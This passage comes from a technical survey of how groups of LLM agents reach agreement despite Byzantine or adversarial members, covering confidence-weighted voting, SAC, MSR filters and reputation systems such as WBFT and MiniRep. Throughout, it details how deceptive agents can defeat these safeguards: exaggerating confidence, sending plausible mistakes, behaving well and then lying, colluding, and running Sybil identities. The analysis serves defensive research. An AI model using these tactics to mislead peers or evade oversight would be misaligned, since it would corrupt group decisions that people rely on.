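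With stronger models in every role, three colluders changed far fewer results: four of 58 (6.9%) with GPT-5 and two of 61 (3.3%) with GPT-6 Astra. These counts are too small to distinguish the two models. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 100% to 10% under CP-WBFT, even though adversaries were a smaller share of its group. The two experiments used different questions and attacks, so comparing them doesn't directly measure the effect of confidence weighting. But a strong model's judgement can't protect it if the protocol makes it copy its most confident neighbour.

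Debate was more fragile in the 2024 experiments by Amayuelas and others, but there a single adversary made up a third of the group and tried to be persuasive. Liu and colleagues say that better-designed arguments and evidence might also convert more honest agents in their own test. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026), a study of LLM councils with persistent adversaries, describes one such case. Two adversaries argued for the wrong answer to a true-or-false question, and the only honest agent proposed that answer in the first round. This single case was chosen as an illustration, and two adversaries among three agents would win a simple majority vote anyway.

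When an adversary persuades another agent, confidence weights can magnify the effect. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that deliberation raised agents' stated confidence by 10.5 points in runs that ended with a wrong answer, compared with 5.5 points in runs that ended with a right one. Confidence was still near 90% at the end of the wrong runs. Agents also became more confident after changing their answer, including when the group ended up wrong.

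Suppose a log-odds vote caps confidence at 0.9, and a single liar persuades one of the four honest agents. If the persuaded agent reports 0.9 for its new answer, the two wrong votes total 4.394, against 4.159 for the three remaining agents at 0.8. A simple majority would still pick the right answer by three votes to two, and summing the confidences would pick it by 2.4 to 1.8. The cap was enough against two liars in the first example, but it fails against one here because the second false vote comes from an agent that believes its answer.

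### Lowering an honest agent's confidence

An adversary that can alter what honest agents read may not need to report high confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, used automated searches to find changes to a model's input that lowered its stated confidence. Most of the changes were meant to preserve the text's meaning. The changes altered the question, the general instructions or the worked example that showed the model how to respond. The main tests used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on medical, factual and reasoning questions, with further checks on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

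The most effective attacks reduced average confidence by up to 30%, though the typical effect was smaller. Two of the methods that altered questions lowered confidence by about 6 and 8 points on average across models and tasks. They also changed initially correct answers, on average 22% of them under one method and 42% under the other, so such an attack would harm a simple majority vote too. These results come from deliberate searches, so ordinary variations in wording should do less damage.

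Lost confidence is a problem for a weighted vote even if every honest agent keeps the right answer. All agents usually receive the same question, so one alteration to it could affect the whole group. If it lowered the four honest agents from 0.8 to 0.6, their total log-odds would fall from 5.545 to 1.622. A single liar reporting 0.9 would then win, and capping reports at 0.9 wouldn't prevent this, because a cap limits only high scores. Summing confidences instead of log-odds would still give the right answer, by 2.4 to 0.9.

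Obadinma and Zhu changed the prompts of single models, so they did not test whether a hostile peer could achieve the same effect through an ordinary debate message. The box-office example does suggest that contrary claims alone can create doubt. Most of the defences they tried either failed to help or made the problem worse.

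## Scoring by the receiver and filtering of outliers

An agent doesn't need its neighbours' confidence scores if it can judge their answers itself. A dishonest agent then gains nothing by reporting a confidence of 1.0, because no rule uses the score. The group's consensus depends instead on how well each agent can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee and colleagues built their alternative to CP-WBFT, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), on such receiver-side scores. Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer. The agents then repeat four steps for T rounds:

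1. Every agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. Each agent gives every answer it receives a score from 0 to 1. The prompt tells its model to solve the problem independently, compare the results and return a single number. If the reply contains no number, the score is 0.5.
3. The agent looks for neighbours whose answers scored strictly below its own, and drops up to F of them, starting with the lowest. F is the number of Byzantine neighbours that the designers want an agent to tolerate.
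4. The agent reads the remaining answers alongside the scores it gave them, and writes a new answer. The prompt tells it to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its own if it believes that one is correct. It then scores its new answer.

Suppose the seven agents from the first example use SAC on a complete graph with F = 3, and an agent that answered 12 scores each 12 at 0.9 and each 18 at 0.2. It drops three of the four agents that answered 18, then revises its answer using the two 12s and the remaining 18. It will probably keep 12, whatever confidence the hostile agent claims.

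At the end, each agent returns its own answer. The honest agents may still disagree, so a group that needs a single answer has to vote.

SAC takes n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds. Each agent makes one call for its initial answer, then two in each round, one to score and one to revise. Seven agents and six rounds need 91 calls, compared with seven for a simple vote. This count assumes that an agent scores all the answers in one call. The scoring prompt in the paper's appendix takes one answer at a time, so with that prompt SAC would need about 350 calls on a complete graph.

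### How many links the filter needs

An agent with few neighbours may have none left to learn from after it drops some, so Lee and colleagues require the topology to be *(F+1)-robust*. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. They also assume that no reliable agent (one that is neither faulty nor adversarial) has more than F Byzantine neighbours.

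With F = 1, the network has to be 2-robust, and a ring of four agents, A–B–C–D–A, is not. If the ring is split into the pairs {A, B} and {C, D}, each agent has only one neighbour in the other pair. If A and B answer 12 while C and D answer 18, each agent can drop the one neighbour that disagrees with it, and the two pairs never influence each other.

Adding a link between A and C fixes this. A now has two neighbours in the other pair and can drop only one of them, so it still receives input from that pair. This fifth link makes the network 2-robust, which is impossible for four agents with fewer links.

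Lee and colleagues derive two properties from the condition. First, after every agent has dropped up to F neighbours, at least one agent's information can still reach all the others. Second, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score that agent gives to any reliable agent's answer.

Neither property guarantees that the answers are correct. If an agent scores a reliable neighbour's correct answer at 0.2 and a hostile answer at 0.3, the hostile answer can pass the filter. The agent whose information reaches everyone may itself be hostile. Suppose A is Byzantine in the five-link network, and B and D both score A's answer above C's. If B and D drop C, they hear only from A.

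The property about scores also has an exception that the proof does not cover. A weak agent that scores its own answer 0.1 may score no neighbour's answer lower, so it drops none of them. It then keeps a hostile answer that it scored 0.2, even if it scored every reliable answer 0.9. The harm is limited because the agent still sees the scores when it revises.

The condition is also weaker than the classical ones for Byzantine agreement, which require a connectivity of at least three when there is one Byzantine agent and no signatures. The five-link network has a connectivity of two.

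### Results under attack

Lee and colleagues tested SAC against the adversary that made CP-WBFT fail by replaying answers to unrelated questions. The table shows accuracy before and after six rounds on a complete graph with F = 3. The last column shows the majority vote among the honest agents' final answers.

| Questions | Strong agents | Weak agents | Honest majority at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
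| MATH, 100 problems | 81% → 78% | 26% → 34% | 78.0% |
| MATH-500 | 68% → 72% | 42% → 55% | 74.6% |
| Commonsense170k, 30 questions | 83% → 82% | 77% → 80% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 74% → 67% | 67% → 72% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25 | 100% → 93% | none in the group | 93.3% |

SAC resists this attack, whereas under CP-WBFT the strong agents finished at 50% or less on all five sets. SAC's results were similar on two sparser graphs that also met the robustness condition. On a sample of 30 MATH problems, the honest majority was right on 87% with one adversary, 83% with two and 93% with three.

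It is less clear whether the agents gained much from talking to one another. An agent that ignored all its neighbours would be just as immune to the adversary, and in four of the five tests the strong agents would have done better that way. On HMMT, a simple majority vote on the first answers would have got every problem right, while SAC got about 7% wrong. Lee and colleagues don't report this vote for the other sets.

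MATH-500 is the best case for SAC, because strong and weak agents both improved. Part of that gain may come from extra computation, since the scoring prompt makes every agent solve the problem again in each round. A control where agents re-solve the problem without input from neighbours would show how much.

SAC's measured accuracy also depends on the number of rounds. On Commonsense170k, where the strong agents ran on GPT-5, their accuracy on the complete graph fell from 83% to 67% after one round. It then stayed between 70% and 80% for four rounds and returned to about its starting level in the sixth. The test used only 30 questions, and stopping it one round earlier would have made SAC look considerably worse.

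### The overconfident weak agent

Lee and colleagues point out that, because of this design, an overconfident faulty agent may give low scores to correct neighbours, drop them and stay wrong.

In the seven-agent example, suppose a weak agent scores its own answer, 18, at 0.8 and the correct answer, 12, at 0.3. With F = 3, it drops the three neighbours that are right. The other three also answered 18, so every answer it keeps supports its mistake. If the other weak agent and the strong agent that made an error do the same, 18 still has four votes after any number of rounds.

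The filter that protects strong agents from bad advice also lets weak agents reject good advice. The MATH results suggest that this happens often, although the paper doesn't publish the agents' scores. The weak agents finished at only 34% accuracy, even though they had four strong neighbours that were each right about 80% of the time. A majority vote over all seven final answers was right on 80% of the problems, so a weak agent that copied the most common answer would have more than doubled its accuracy.

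### Filters that drop extreme numbers

SAC adapts mean-subsequence-reduced (MSR) filters, a family of methods that goes back to work by Dolev and others in 1986. Agents use these filters to bring the numbers they hold close together. Each agent sorts the numbers it receives, discards the f largest and f smallest, and averages the rest.

Suppose five honest agents send 20, 21, 23, 24 and 26, and two Byzantine agents both send 50. The plain average is 30.6, higher than any honest value. With f = 2, the filter removes 20, 21 and both 50s, and the average of the rest is 24.3.

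With at most f Byzantine agents, every surviving number lies within the honest range. If one were larger than every honest value, it and the f discarded numbers above it would all have to come from Byzantine agents, which would make f + 1 of them. The same argument applies at the low end. SAC sorts scores instead of values and discards only the low ones, since a high score is a reason to keep an answer.

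LLM agents are bad at agreeing on a number without such help. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gave each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 a random whole number between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent sent everyone a proposal with a justification and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all honest agents then held the same number, which had to be one of their starting values.

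Even with no adversary, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Telling Qwen3-14B that Byzantine agents might exist lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The task is trivial for ordinary software. All agents saw the same proposals, so without adversaries they could have agreed after one round by adopting the smallest number. Most failures were timeouts rather than agreement on a bad value. Adding Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones made timeouts more common, but wrong agreements stayed rare.

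Anand and Pappas used an MSR filter to remove extreme proposals before the agents saw the list. Their 15 honest agents ran on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and the filter raised agreement on complete graphs to about 100%. At the highest randomness setting they tried, groups with two or four Byzantine agents never agreed in ten attempts without the filter. With it, groups with two Byzantine agents agreed in all ten attempts, and groups with four agreed in nine.

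Even with no adversary to remove, the filter with f = 6 raised agreement among the 15 honest agents from 60% to 100%. It left each agent with only two or three proposals from the middle of the list, and much of the benefit probably came from giving every agent a short and nearly identical list.

The filter also kept working beyond the one-third limit, but the Byzantine agents were easy to filter out because they pushed towards the ends of the range and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary could evade it by proposing values inside the honest range. On a less connected graph, when the number of Byzantine agents was within the theoretical limit, the agents already agreed most of the time without the filter, and it added little.

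### Why answers are harder to filter than numbers

If any number is acceptable, agents can choose the middle of the range. On a mathematics question, however, averaging the answers 12 and 18 gives 15, which no agent proposed and which is wrong. Answers such as "Sydney" and "Canberra" have no order, so there is no largest or smallest one to discard.

Software can instead convert each text into a vector and discard texts that lie far from the rest. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* tests this with ten agents, two of them Byzantine, that judge climate claims. Each agent returns a verdict (the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient) and its reasoning.

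The protocol matches these responses in two stages. It first groups them by verdict and requires 2f + 1 = 5 agents in the largest group. A language model then turns each response in that group into a vector, and the protocol looks for five responses within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of a central one. If it finds them, it certifies the verdict and a summary vector of the reasoning. If not, it certifies the verdict alone when that verdict leads by at least one vote, and aborts when there is no lead.

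Verdicts are simple to match, but a poor counting rule can let Byzantine agents change the outcome. In one round, five honest agents chose "insufficient" and three chose "support". Both Byzantine agents voted "support", which made a 5–5 tie. A fixed rule broke ties in favour of "support", so the protocol certified the honest minority's verdict. Requiring a lead of one vote in both branches prevents this.

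Matching the reasoning worked badly because honest responses varied so much. A tenth of them lay more than 0.99 radians from their centre. When adversaries kept the majority's verdict but corrupted the argument for it, their responses typically lay 0.58 to 0.85 radians from that centre. A limit loose enough to keep 90% of honest responses would therefore let the typical attack through.

A cruder test counts how many words a response shares with the others. With limits that rejected 5% of honest responses, it caught 38% to 80% of the attacks, depending on their type, while the vectors caught 0% to 8%. An adversary could probably defeat the word count by copying the honest agents' vocabulary and changing how the words relate.

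Shorter answers reduce the problem. In a pilot with eight claims, limiting answers to six words cut the typical distance between honest responses from 0.43 to 0.02 radians, while attacks stayed near 0.69. At that length, though, the honest answers are almost identical strings, so they can be compared directly, without vectors.

Any filter based on similarity can also discard correct answers when most agents are wrong. In the seven-agent example, four agents say 18 and three give the correct answer, 12, so the correct answers are the outliers. SAC avoids this by filtering on each agent's opinion of an answer instead of the answer's distance from the others.

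### Separate evaluators and a robust average

Each agent in SAC judges answers for itself, so a weak agent has to rely on its own poor judgement. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer the question and separate evaluator agents score every answer.

Each evaluator gives an answer five scores from 0 to 20, for contradicting known facts, inventing facts, departing from the instructions, departing from the context and faulty logic. Higher scores are better. The evaluators exchange their scores through a broadcast protocol that prevents equivocation. Each then combines the score vectors A¹ to Aⁿ for an answer by taking their *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

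$$\arg\min_z\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert z-A^k\rVert$$

The group returns the answer with the highest combined score. In a published example with eight honest evaluators and one liar, the honest evaluators gave the best answer an average of 88.8 out of 100, and the liar gave it 0. The average of all nine scores is 78.9, while the geometric median is 88.2.

Jo and Park then added more lying evaluators, which gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to all the others. The geometric median chose a correct answer with up to six liars but failed with seven, even though the eight honest evaluators still formed a majority. If the honest scores stayed as published, an ordinary average would have tolerated five liars, only one fewer than the geometric median. The median of each answer's total scores would have tolerated all seven, because the lowest honest score for the best answer was 66 and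 the highest for the hostile answer was 39.

The hostile answer was also easy to spot because the researchers had inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. A robust average limits the damage from lying evaluators, but it can't correct honest ones' mistakes. In the same example, a wrong answer scored 83.0 and ranked fourth of ten, while a correct one scored only 55.6.

On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, DecentLLMs was right 71% of the time. Jo and Park compare this with 64% and 50% for two voting protocols, but they didn't run those protocols. They assumed that one would accept the answer ranked about a third of the way down the evaluators' list and that the other would accept the middle answer. The comparison therefore shows that higher-ranked answers were more often correct, but it doesn't show that DecentLLMs outperforms voting.

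Two other figures would help to interpret the 71%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures selection by the share of questions with at least one right answer in the pool, minus the share on which the method picks a right one. Jo and Park don't report the first share, so the remaining 29% could be due to wrong answers from the workers or poor selection by the evaluators. They also don't report the evaluators' own accuracy on the questions. The evaluators included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, while the workers were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the evaluators might well have scored higher than 71% by answering alone.

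### Whether judging is easier than answering

SAC and DecentLLMs are most useful if a model can recognise a right answer more reliably than it can produce one. Most research finds that it can, according to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026). In *Hard2Verify* (2025), for example, three models checked the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. On all but a few problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was larger than the share they had written correctly.

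Such comparisons can flatter the judge. Someone who guesses between "right" and "wrong" succeeds half the time, while someone who guesses the answer to an open question almost never does. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) proposes measuring *verifier gain* instead, the improvement we can expect from keeping only the answers a judge accepts. If a share p of answers is correct, and the judge accepts right answers with probability h and wrong ones with probability m, then

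$$\text{gain}=\frac{ph}{ph+(1-p)m}-p$$

Suppose 90% of answers are correct and a judge accepts everything. Its verdicts are 90% accurate, but its gain is zero. Now suppose 40% of answers are correct, and a judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are 74% accurate, but 64% of the answers it accepts are correct, a gain of 24 points over the original 40%.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* found larger gains from verification in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. An agent can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it, even if finding the solution took many steps, but it has no similar shortcut for checking the year of an obscure treaty. A model may recognise a fact it can't recall, but *The Future of Facts* (2026) treats this as separate from checking a calculation. SAC loses much of the advantage in mathematics because its scoring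 prompt requires the agent to solve the whole problem again before judging.

The gain also depends on how well the receiving agent judges answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) notes that models better at solving a problem also tend to be better at checking solutions to it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that, on popular benchmarks, judging an answer without a reference solution can be almost as hard as producing one, and that smaller models judge worse. The agents that most need their neighbours' help are therefore the least able to tell which neighbours to trust, which fits the weak agents' small gain on MATH.

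An adversary makes judging even harder because it can look for the wrong answer that judges are most likely to accept, whereas the probability m is an average over ordinary mistakes. If the adversary has a copy of the honest agents' model, it can ask that model the question many times and send the most common mistake. An honest agent that solves the problem again before scoring may well make the same mistake and rate the adversary's answer highly. The published tests of SAC and DecentLLMs used irrelevant answers, advertisements and altered numbers, which are all much easier to reject.

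## Weights based on track record

A plausible wrong answer can fool every agent that judges it, but once the group learns the truth, it can count the mistake against the agent that sent the answer. The group can penalise agents whose confidence reports prove inaccurate, or it can ignore those reports and weight each agent by its track record.

### Penalties for misreported confidence

Suppose an agent believes that its answer is right with probability p, and reports a confidence of c. When the truth comes out, it pays the Brier penalty that Damani and colleagues used in training, (1−c)² if the answer was right and c² if it was wrong. Its expected penalty is

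$$\begin{aligned}E&=p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2\\&=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)\end{aligned}$$

The agent's report c affects only the first term of the second line, so the agent does best by reporting c = p. A penalty with this property is a *proper scoring rule*.

An agent with 0.6 confidence in its answer has an expected penalty, under squared error, of 0.24 if it reports 0.6 and 0.40 if it reports 1.0. Without the squaring, the expected penalties would be 0.48 and 0.40, so the agent would lower its expected penalty by exaggerating its confidence.

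The incentive works only if the group eventually learns the right answer, the agent keeps its identity long enough to be penalized, and the penalty affects its behavior. Recording a bad score on a server doesn't change how a deployed LLM behaves unless its operator retrains it or alters its instructions.

An adversary with another goal can accept the penalty. Suppose its penalty is normally 0.1 per question, and on one question out of 100 it reports 1.0 confidence in an answer it knows is wrong. Its average penalty rises from 0.100 to 0.109. The adversary will lie if that one wrong decision is worth more to it than a slightly better score.

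### Three trusted agents against seven honest ones

Beta Reputation, a method from 2002, estimates an agent's accuracy from its past results. It starts every agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then adds the real ones. An agent with s right answers and u wrong ones has an estimated accuracy of (s+1)/(s+u+2).

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) describes how an adversary could exploit a track record. In its example, ten agents must find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9, which is (3, −1). Seven honest agents answer correctly, while three malicious agents with good reputations answer (3, 1).

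Suppose each malicious agent got 28 of the previous 30 questions right, and each honest agent got 18 right. Their estimated accuracies are 29/32 = 0.906 and 19/32 = 0.594. If the group treats the question as a choice between the two answers and uses log-odds weights, each malicious agent has a weight of 2.269 and each honest agent has a weight of 0.379. The wrong answer wins by 6.81 to 2.66.

The honest agents would have needed an estimated accuracy of about 73% to win. They would also have won, by 4.16 to 2.72, if each side's score had been the sum of its agents' estimated accuracies.

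### Weights inside a blockchain protocol

Luo and colleagues combine two kinds of record in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*. Their protocol, WBFT, gives model j the weight

$$W_j=\alpha\frac{Q_j}{\sum_k Q_k}+\beta\frac{T_j}{\sum_k T_k},\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

where Q scores the quality of a model's answers and T scores its trustworthiness. The model that receives the user's question leads the round and sets the weights. The round has five steps:

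1. The leader writes an answer and sends it to the other voting models.
2. Each of them writes its own answer, and votes for the leader's unless it considers its own better.
3. If more than two thirds of the weight supports the leader's answer, counting the leader's own weight, the leader sends out a signed proof of the result.
4. The others check the proof and confirm it. If they again make up more than two thirds of the weight with the leader, the leader adds the answer to a blockchain.
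5. The leader revises the weights for the next round, using the others' answers and votes.

The vote can only accept or reject the leader's answer. The weight update doesn't use the correct answer, so a model's track record consists of other models' opinions of it.

The models have no track record before the first round, so 15 volunteers rated ten models on tasks such as recalling earlier conversation, reasoning and writing code. Average ratings ranged from 77.6 for SparkDesk V4.0 to 88.7 for Qwen 2.5. Luo and colleagues then converted the ratings into positions on a bell curve, which gave Qwen a quality weight of 0.206, nearly eight times SparkDesk's 0.027.

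Such weights can undermine the protocol's safety proofs, which assume that Byzantine models have less than a third of the total weight. Ten equally weighted models could include three Byzantine ones without violating this assumption. But under the quality weights alone, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o together have 38% of the weight, so the assumption fails if both are Byzantine.

The simulations drew trust scores at random from an assumed bell curve. Luo and colleagues measured security as the chance that the leader's answer gets more than two thirds of the weight, and found that more unequal trust weights improved it. But they assumed that a model's vote doesn't depend on its weight, so trusted models were no better at judging answers.

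The improvement can then come entirely from how votes are counted. Suppose each of ten models independently supports an answer with probability 0.5. With equal weights, the answer passes if at least seven models support it, which happens 17% of the time. If one model has all the weight, the answer passes 50% of the time, though it is no more likely to be right.

Volunteers were more satisfied with WBFT's answers than with those of a single model or an unprotected group. However, the starting weights had been set using ratings from the same 15 people on the same set of questions.

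### Reliability in similar debates

An agent's overall record may say little about an unusual question. The system in *Remember and Reweight*, by Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), looks instead at how each agent did in similar debates. Each agent has a memory of past debates, which includes everyone's responses and whether they were right. During a new debate, it retrieves K cases that resemble the current situation. It then estimates the reliability of peer j as

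$$c_j=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{jk}\,z_{jk}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{jk}}$$

where s_jk is the similarity between the peer's current response and its response in case k, and z_jk is 1 if that earlier response was right and 0 if it was wrong.

Suppose an agent retrieves three cases, with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the peer was right in the first and third. The peer's reliability is (0.9 + 0.5)/2.0 = 0.70. If all three responses were about equally similar to the current one, the result would be close to 2/3, the peer's unweighted success rate.

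The system uses this number to label the peer's response, not as a voting weight. The agent sees a "high confidence" label if the number is above 0.55 and a "low confidence" label if it is below 0.45. The agent also reads the retrieved cases. When most agents already agree, the system retrieves more varied cases, since the majority may share a misconception.

Jin and colleagues tested three agents over three rounds on mathematics, economics, engineering and common misconceptions. The table shows average accuracy across the four subjects.

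| Model | Plain debate | Labels only | Retrieved cases only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 57.6% | 58.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.4% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

The full system gained 0.9 to 3.6 points over plain debate. The labels alone, which are the part based on each peer's record, gained 0 to 1.1 points.

The gains were larger on questions where most agents started with a wrong answer. On economics questions of this kind, the full system raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 17.7% to 29.4%. The labels helped agents with correct answers resist the majority in three of the four subjects. In engineering, they cut Qwen2.5 agents' rate of abandoning a right answer from 41.0% to 25.5%.

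The method requires a known outcome for every stored debate. Jin and colleagues used benchmark answers for this and kept the memory fixed during the test. They warn that the memory may become less useful as tasks change, and that it could strengthen a wrong consensus if it is full of mistakes.

Their main experiments include no hostile agents. An adversary might exploit the formula by writing a false answer in the style of its earlier correct ones, because the similarity score doesn't test whether the new answer is right.

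### A check on the current answer

MiniRep adds such a test. Before each vote, it gives every answer a quality score based on agreement with the other answers and on the output of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained to judge whether an answer is correct. When measuring agreement, it counts copies of the same model as a single source. A separate small neural network checks for signs of an attack, such as an instruction to ignore the rules or a false claim that everyone agrees.

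MiniRep bases an agent's weight on its track record, then adjusts it for the quality of the current answer and any signs of an attack. If MiniRep blocks an answer as suspicious, the penalties multiply the agent's weight by less than 0.00001, however good its record, and the agent stays restricted for the next three tasks.

An agent's recent-quality record falls faster than it recovers. One answer of quality 0.2 lowers a record of 0.80 to 0.62, and a following answer of quality 0.8 raises it only to 0.63. This heavily penalizes agents that alternate between good behaviour and attacks, but it also penalizes honest mistakes.

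MiniRep limits the influence of agents that run the same model, since their errors are correlated. If m copies have equal weights, their combined weight cannot exceed

$$1+0.15(\sqrt m-1)$$

times the weight of one copy. Three copies therefore count for at most 1.11 agents. In the circle example, this cap would reduce the malicious agents' total from 6.81 to 2.52 if they all ran one model. The seven honest agents would then win with 2.66, provided that each ran a different model. If the honest agents were the copies, the cap would weaken them instead.

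Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep with ten agents, three of them malicious, against seven attacks:

- *Random coordinated:* the malicious agents send the same random wrong answer.
- *Optimized coordinated:* they search for the wrong answer likely to do the most damage.
- *Diverse collusion:* they send different responses that support the same wrong conclusion.
- *On-off:* they behave well for 30 tasks, then attack on every later one.
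- *Adaptive:* they also build a reputation first, but only some of them attack at a time.
- *Arithmetic operator:* an agent changes one operation in an otherwise honest response.
- *Boundary value:* an agent changes one limit or constant.

They combined these attacks with four mixes of models and four choices of malicious agents, which gave 112 conditions for each set of 100 tasks. The baselines included equal votes, Beta Reputation and EigenTrust, which comes from file-sharing networks. The table compares MiniRep with the best baseline in each column. Pass rate is the share of programs that pass all tests, and F1 gives partial credit for overlapping emotion labels.

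| Task and measure | Best baseline, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best baseline, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, accuracy | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| HumanEval Pro (programming), pass rate | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| GoEmotions (emotion labels), exact match | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| GoEmotions, F1 | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

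MiniRep clearly helped on MATH, but without an attack, equal votes did better on programming and on F1. MiniRep's lead of 0.23 points on attacked programming tasks is negligible. On GoEmotions, it also used a different rule for combining labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

On MATH, MiniRep scored higher than Beta Reputation under attack because it was much more accurate to begin with, not because it resisted attacks better. MiniRep lost 4.80 points when attacked and Beta Reputation lost 0.88, which reduced MiniRep's lead from 11.50 points to 7.58.

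That advantage may have little to do with history. All the reputation methods received the small judge's scores after each task, but only MiniRep used them before the vote. Zhang and colleagues did not test the system without the judge, or the judge without a history. With the weakest mix of models, MiniRep scored 35.71% on attacked MATH tasks, slightly below Beta Reputation's 36.04%.

MiniRep's "track record" accumulates the judge's scores and the agents' agreement with one another. It doesn't record whether answers were correct, because MiniRep never receives the correct answers, even after a task is complete. The judge gave low scores to about 98% of the malicious MATH answers, but also to about 45% of the others, some of which were honest mistakes.

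MiniRep's attack detector flagged only about 35% of malicious answers on MATH and 10% on programming. Zhang and colleagues let it flag at most three of the ten agents to match the true number of adversaries, which a real group wouldn't know.

### Defectors, newcomers and colluders

An agent can earn trust by behaving well and then use it to attack. Suppose an agent with 30 right answers and no wrong ones starts to lie on every question. Beta Reputation's estimate of its accuracy starts at 31/32 and falls to one half only after 30 false answers. The log-odds rule therefore gives all 30 false answers positive weight in the group's vote.

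The obvious remedy is to give old results less weight. One of Zhang and colleagues' baselines updates an agent's score after each task by adding 85% of the old score to 15% of the new result. An agent with a perfect score that turned hostile would then fall below one half after five false answers, provided they were marked as false. But an honest agent's score would be about as unreliable as a score from a 12-question test.

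The on-off attack tests this kind of betrayal. With seven strong and three weak agents, MiniRep passed 81% to 82% of programming tasks, depending on which agents were malicious. The best baseline in each case passed 78% to 81%, and equal voting passed only 45% to 48%. Equal voting probably did badly because honest agents rarely write identical programs, so three copies of one bad program could form the largest group.

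Forgetting doesn't help against an agent that attacks rarely. An adversary that answers 90% of questions correctly and lies on the other 10% has the same record as an honest agent with 90% accuracy. The honest agent errs on questions that are hard for it, while the adversary can save its lies for the most important decisions.

An agent that has ruined its reputation can return under a new name. Under Beta Reputation, a newcomer starts with an estimated accuracy of 0.5, so any agent below that gains by starting again. If newcomers have any weight, an adversary can also register many at once, in a *Sybil attack*. Giving newcomers a log-odds weight of zero prevents both, but honest newcomers then have no influence until they build a record.

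MiniRep's cap would limit the combined weight of a hundred equally weighted copies of one model to 2.35 times the weight of a single copy. The cap works only if the group knows which agents run the same model. Zhang and colleagues assume that the group knows this and that agents keep the same identities over time, and they suggest that a registry could supply the information about models. Unless someone verifies what each agent runs, an adversary could evade the cap by registering copies under the names of different models.

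Colluders can also raise one another's reputations when agents judge their peers. In WBFT, a Byzantine leader can favour its allies when it sets the weights. MiniRep rewards agreement, so three colluders running on different models support one another's quality scores.

Honest agents can cause the same problem without colluding. If most of them share a misconception, an agent with the right answer may receive a low quality score and have less influence on the next question. Scoring agents against verified answers would prevent this, but many groups need a vote because nobody has verified the answer.

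### History, self-report and receiver scores

The three sources of weight contain different evidence about the current question.

| Source of weight | Evidence about the current question | How an adversary can exploit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Track record | How the agent did on earlier questions, perhaps similar ones | Behave well, then lie |
| Self-reported confidence | The agent's own doubts about this answer | Report any number |
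| Receiver's score | The receiver's assessment of this answer | Send a plausible mistake |

In the earlier example, three agents each know a different half of the topics well, but their overall records are identical. Weighting votes by those records therefore gives the same result as a majority vote, while honest confidence reports improve on it. Separate records for each topic could help just as much as confidence reports if the group has enough past questions on every topic and can tell which topic a new question belongs to.

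A group can also use an agent's record to recalibrate the agent's confidence reports, as it would with labelled questions. This requires much more data than estimating a single average, because 30 reports spread evenly over ten confidence levels give only three results per level.
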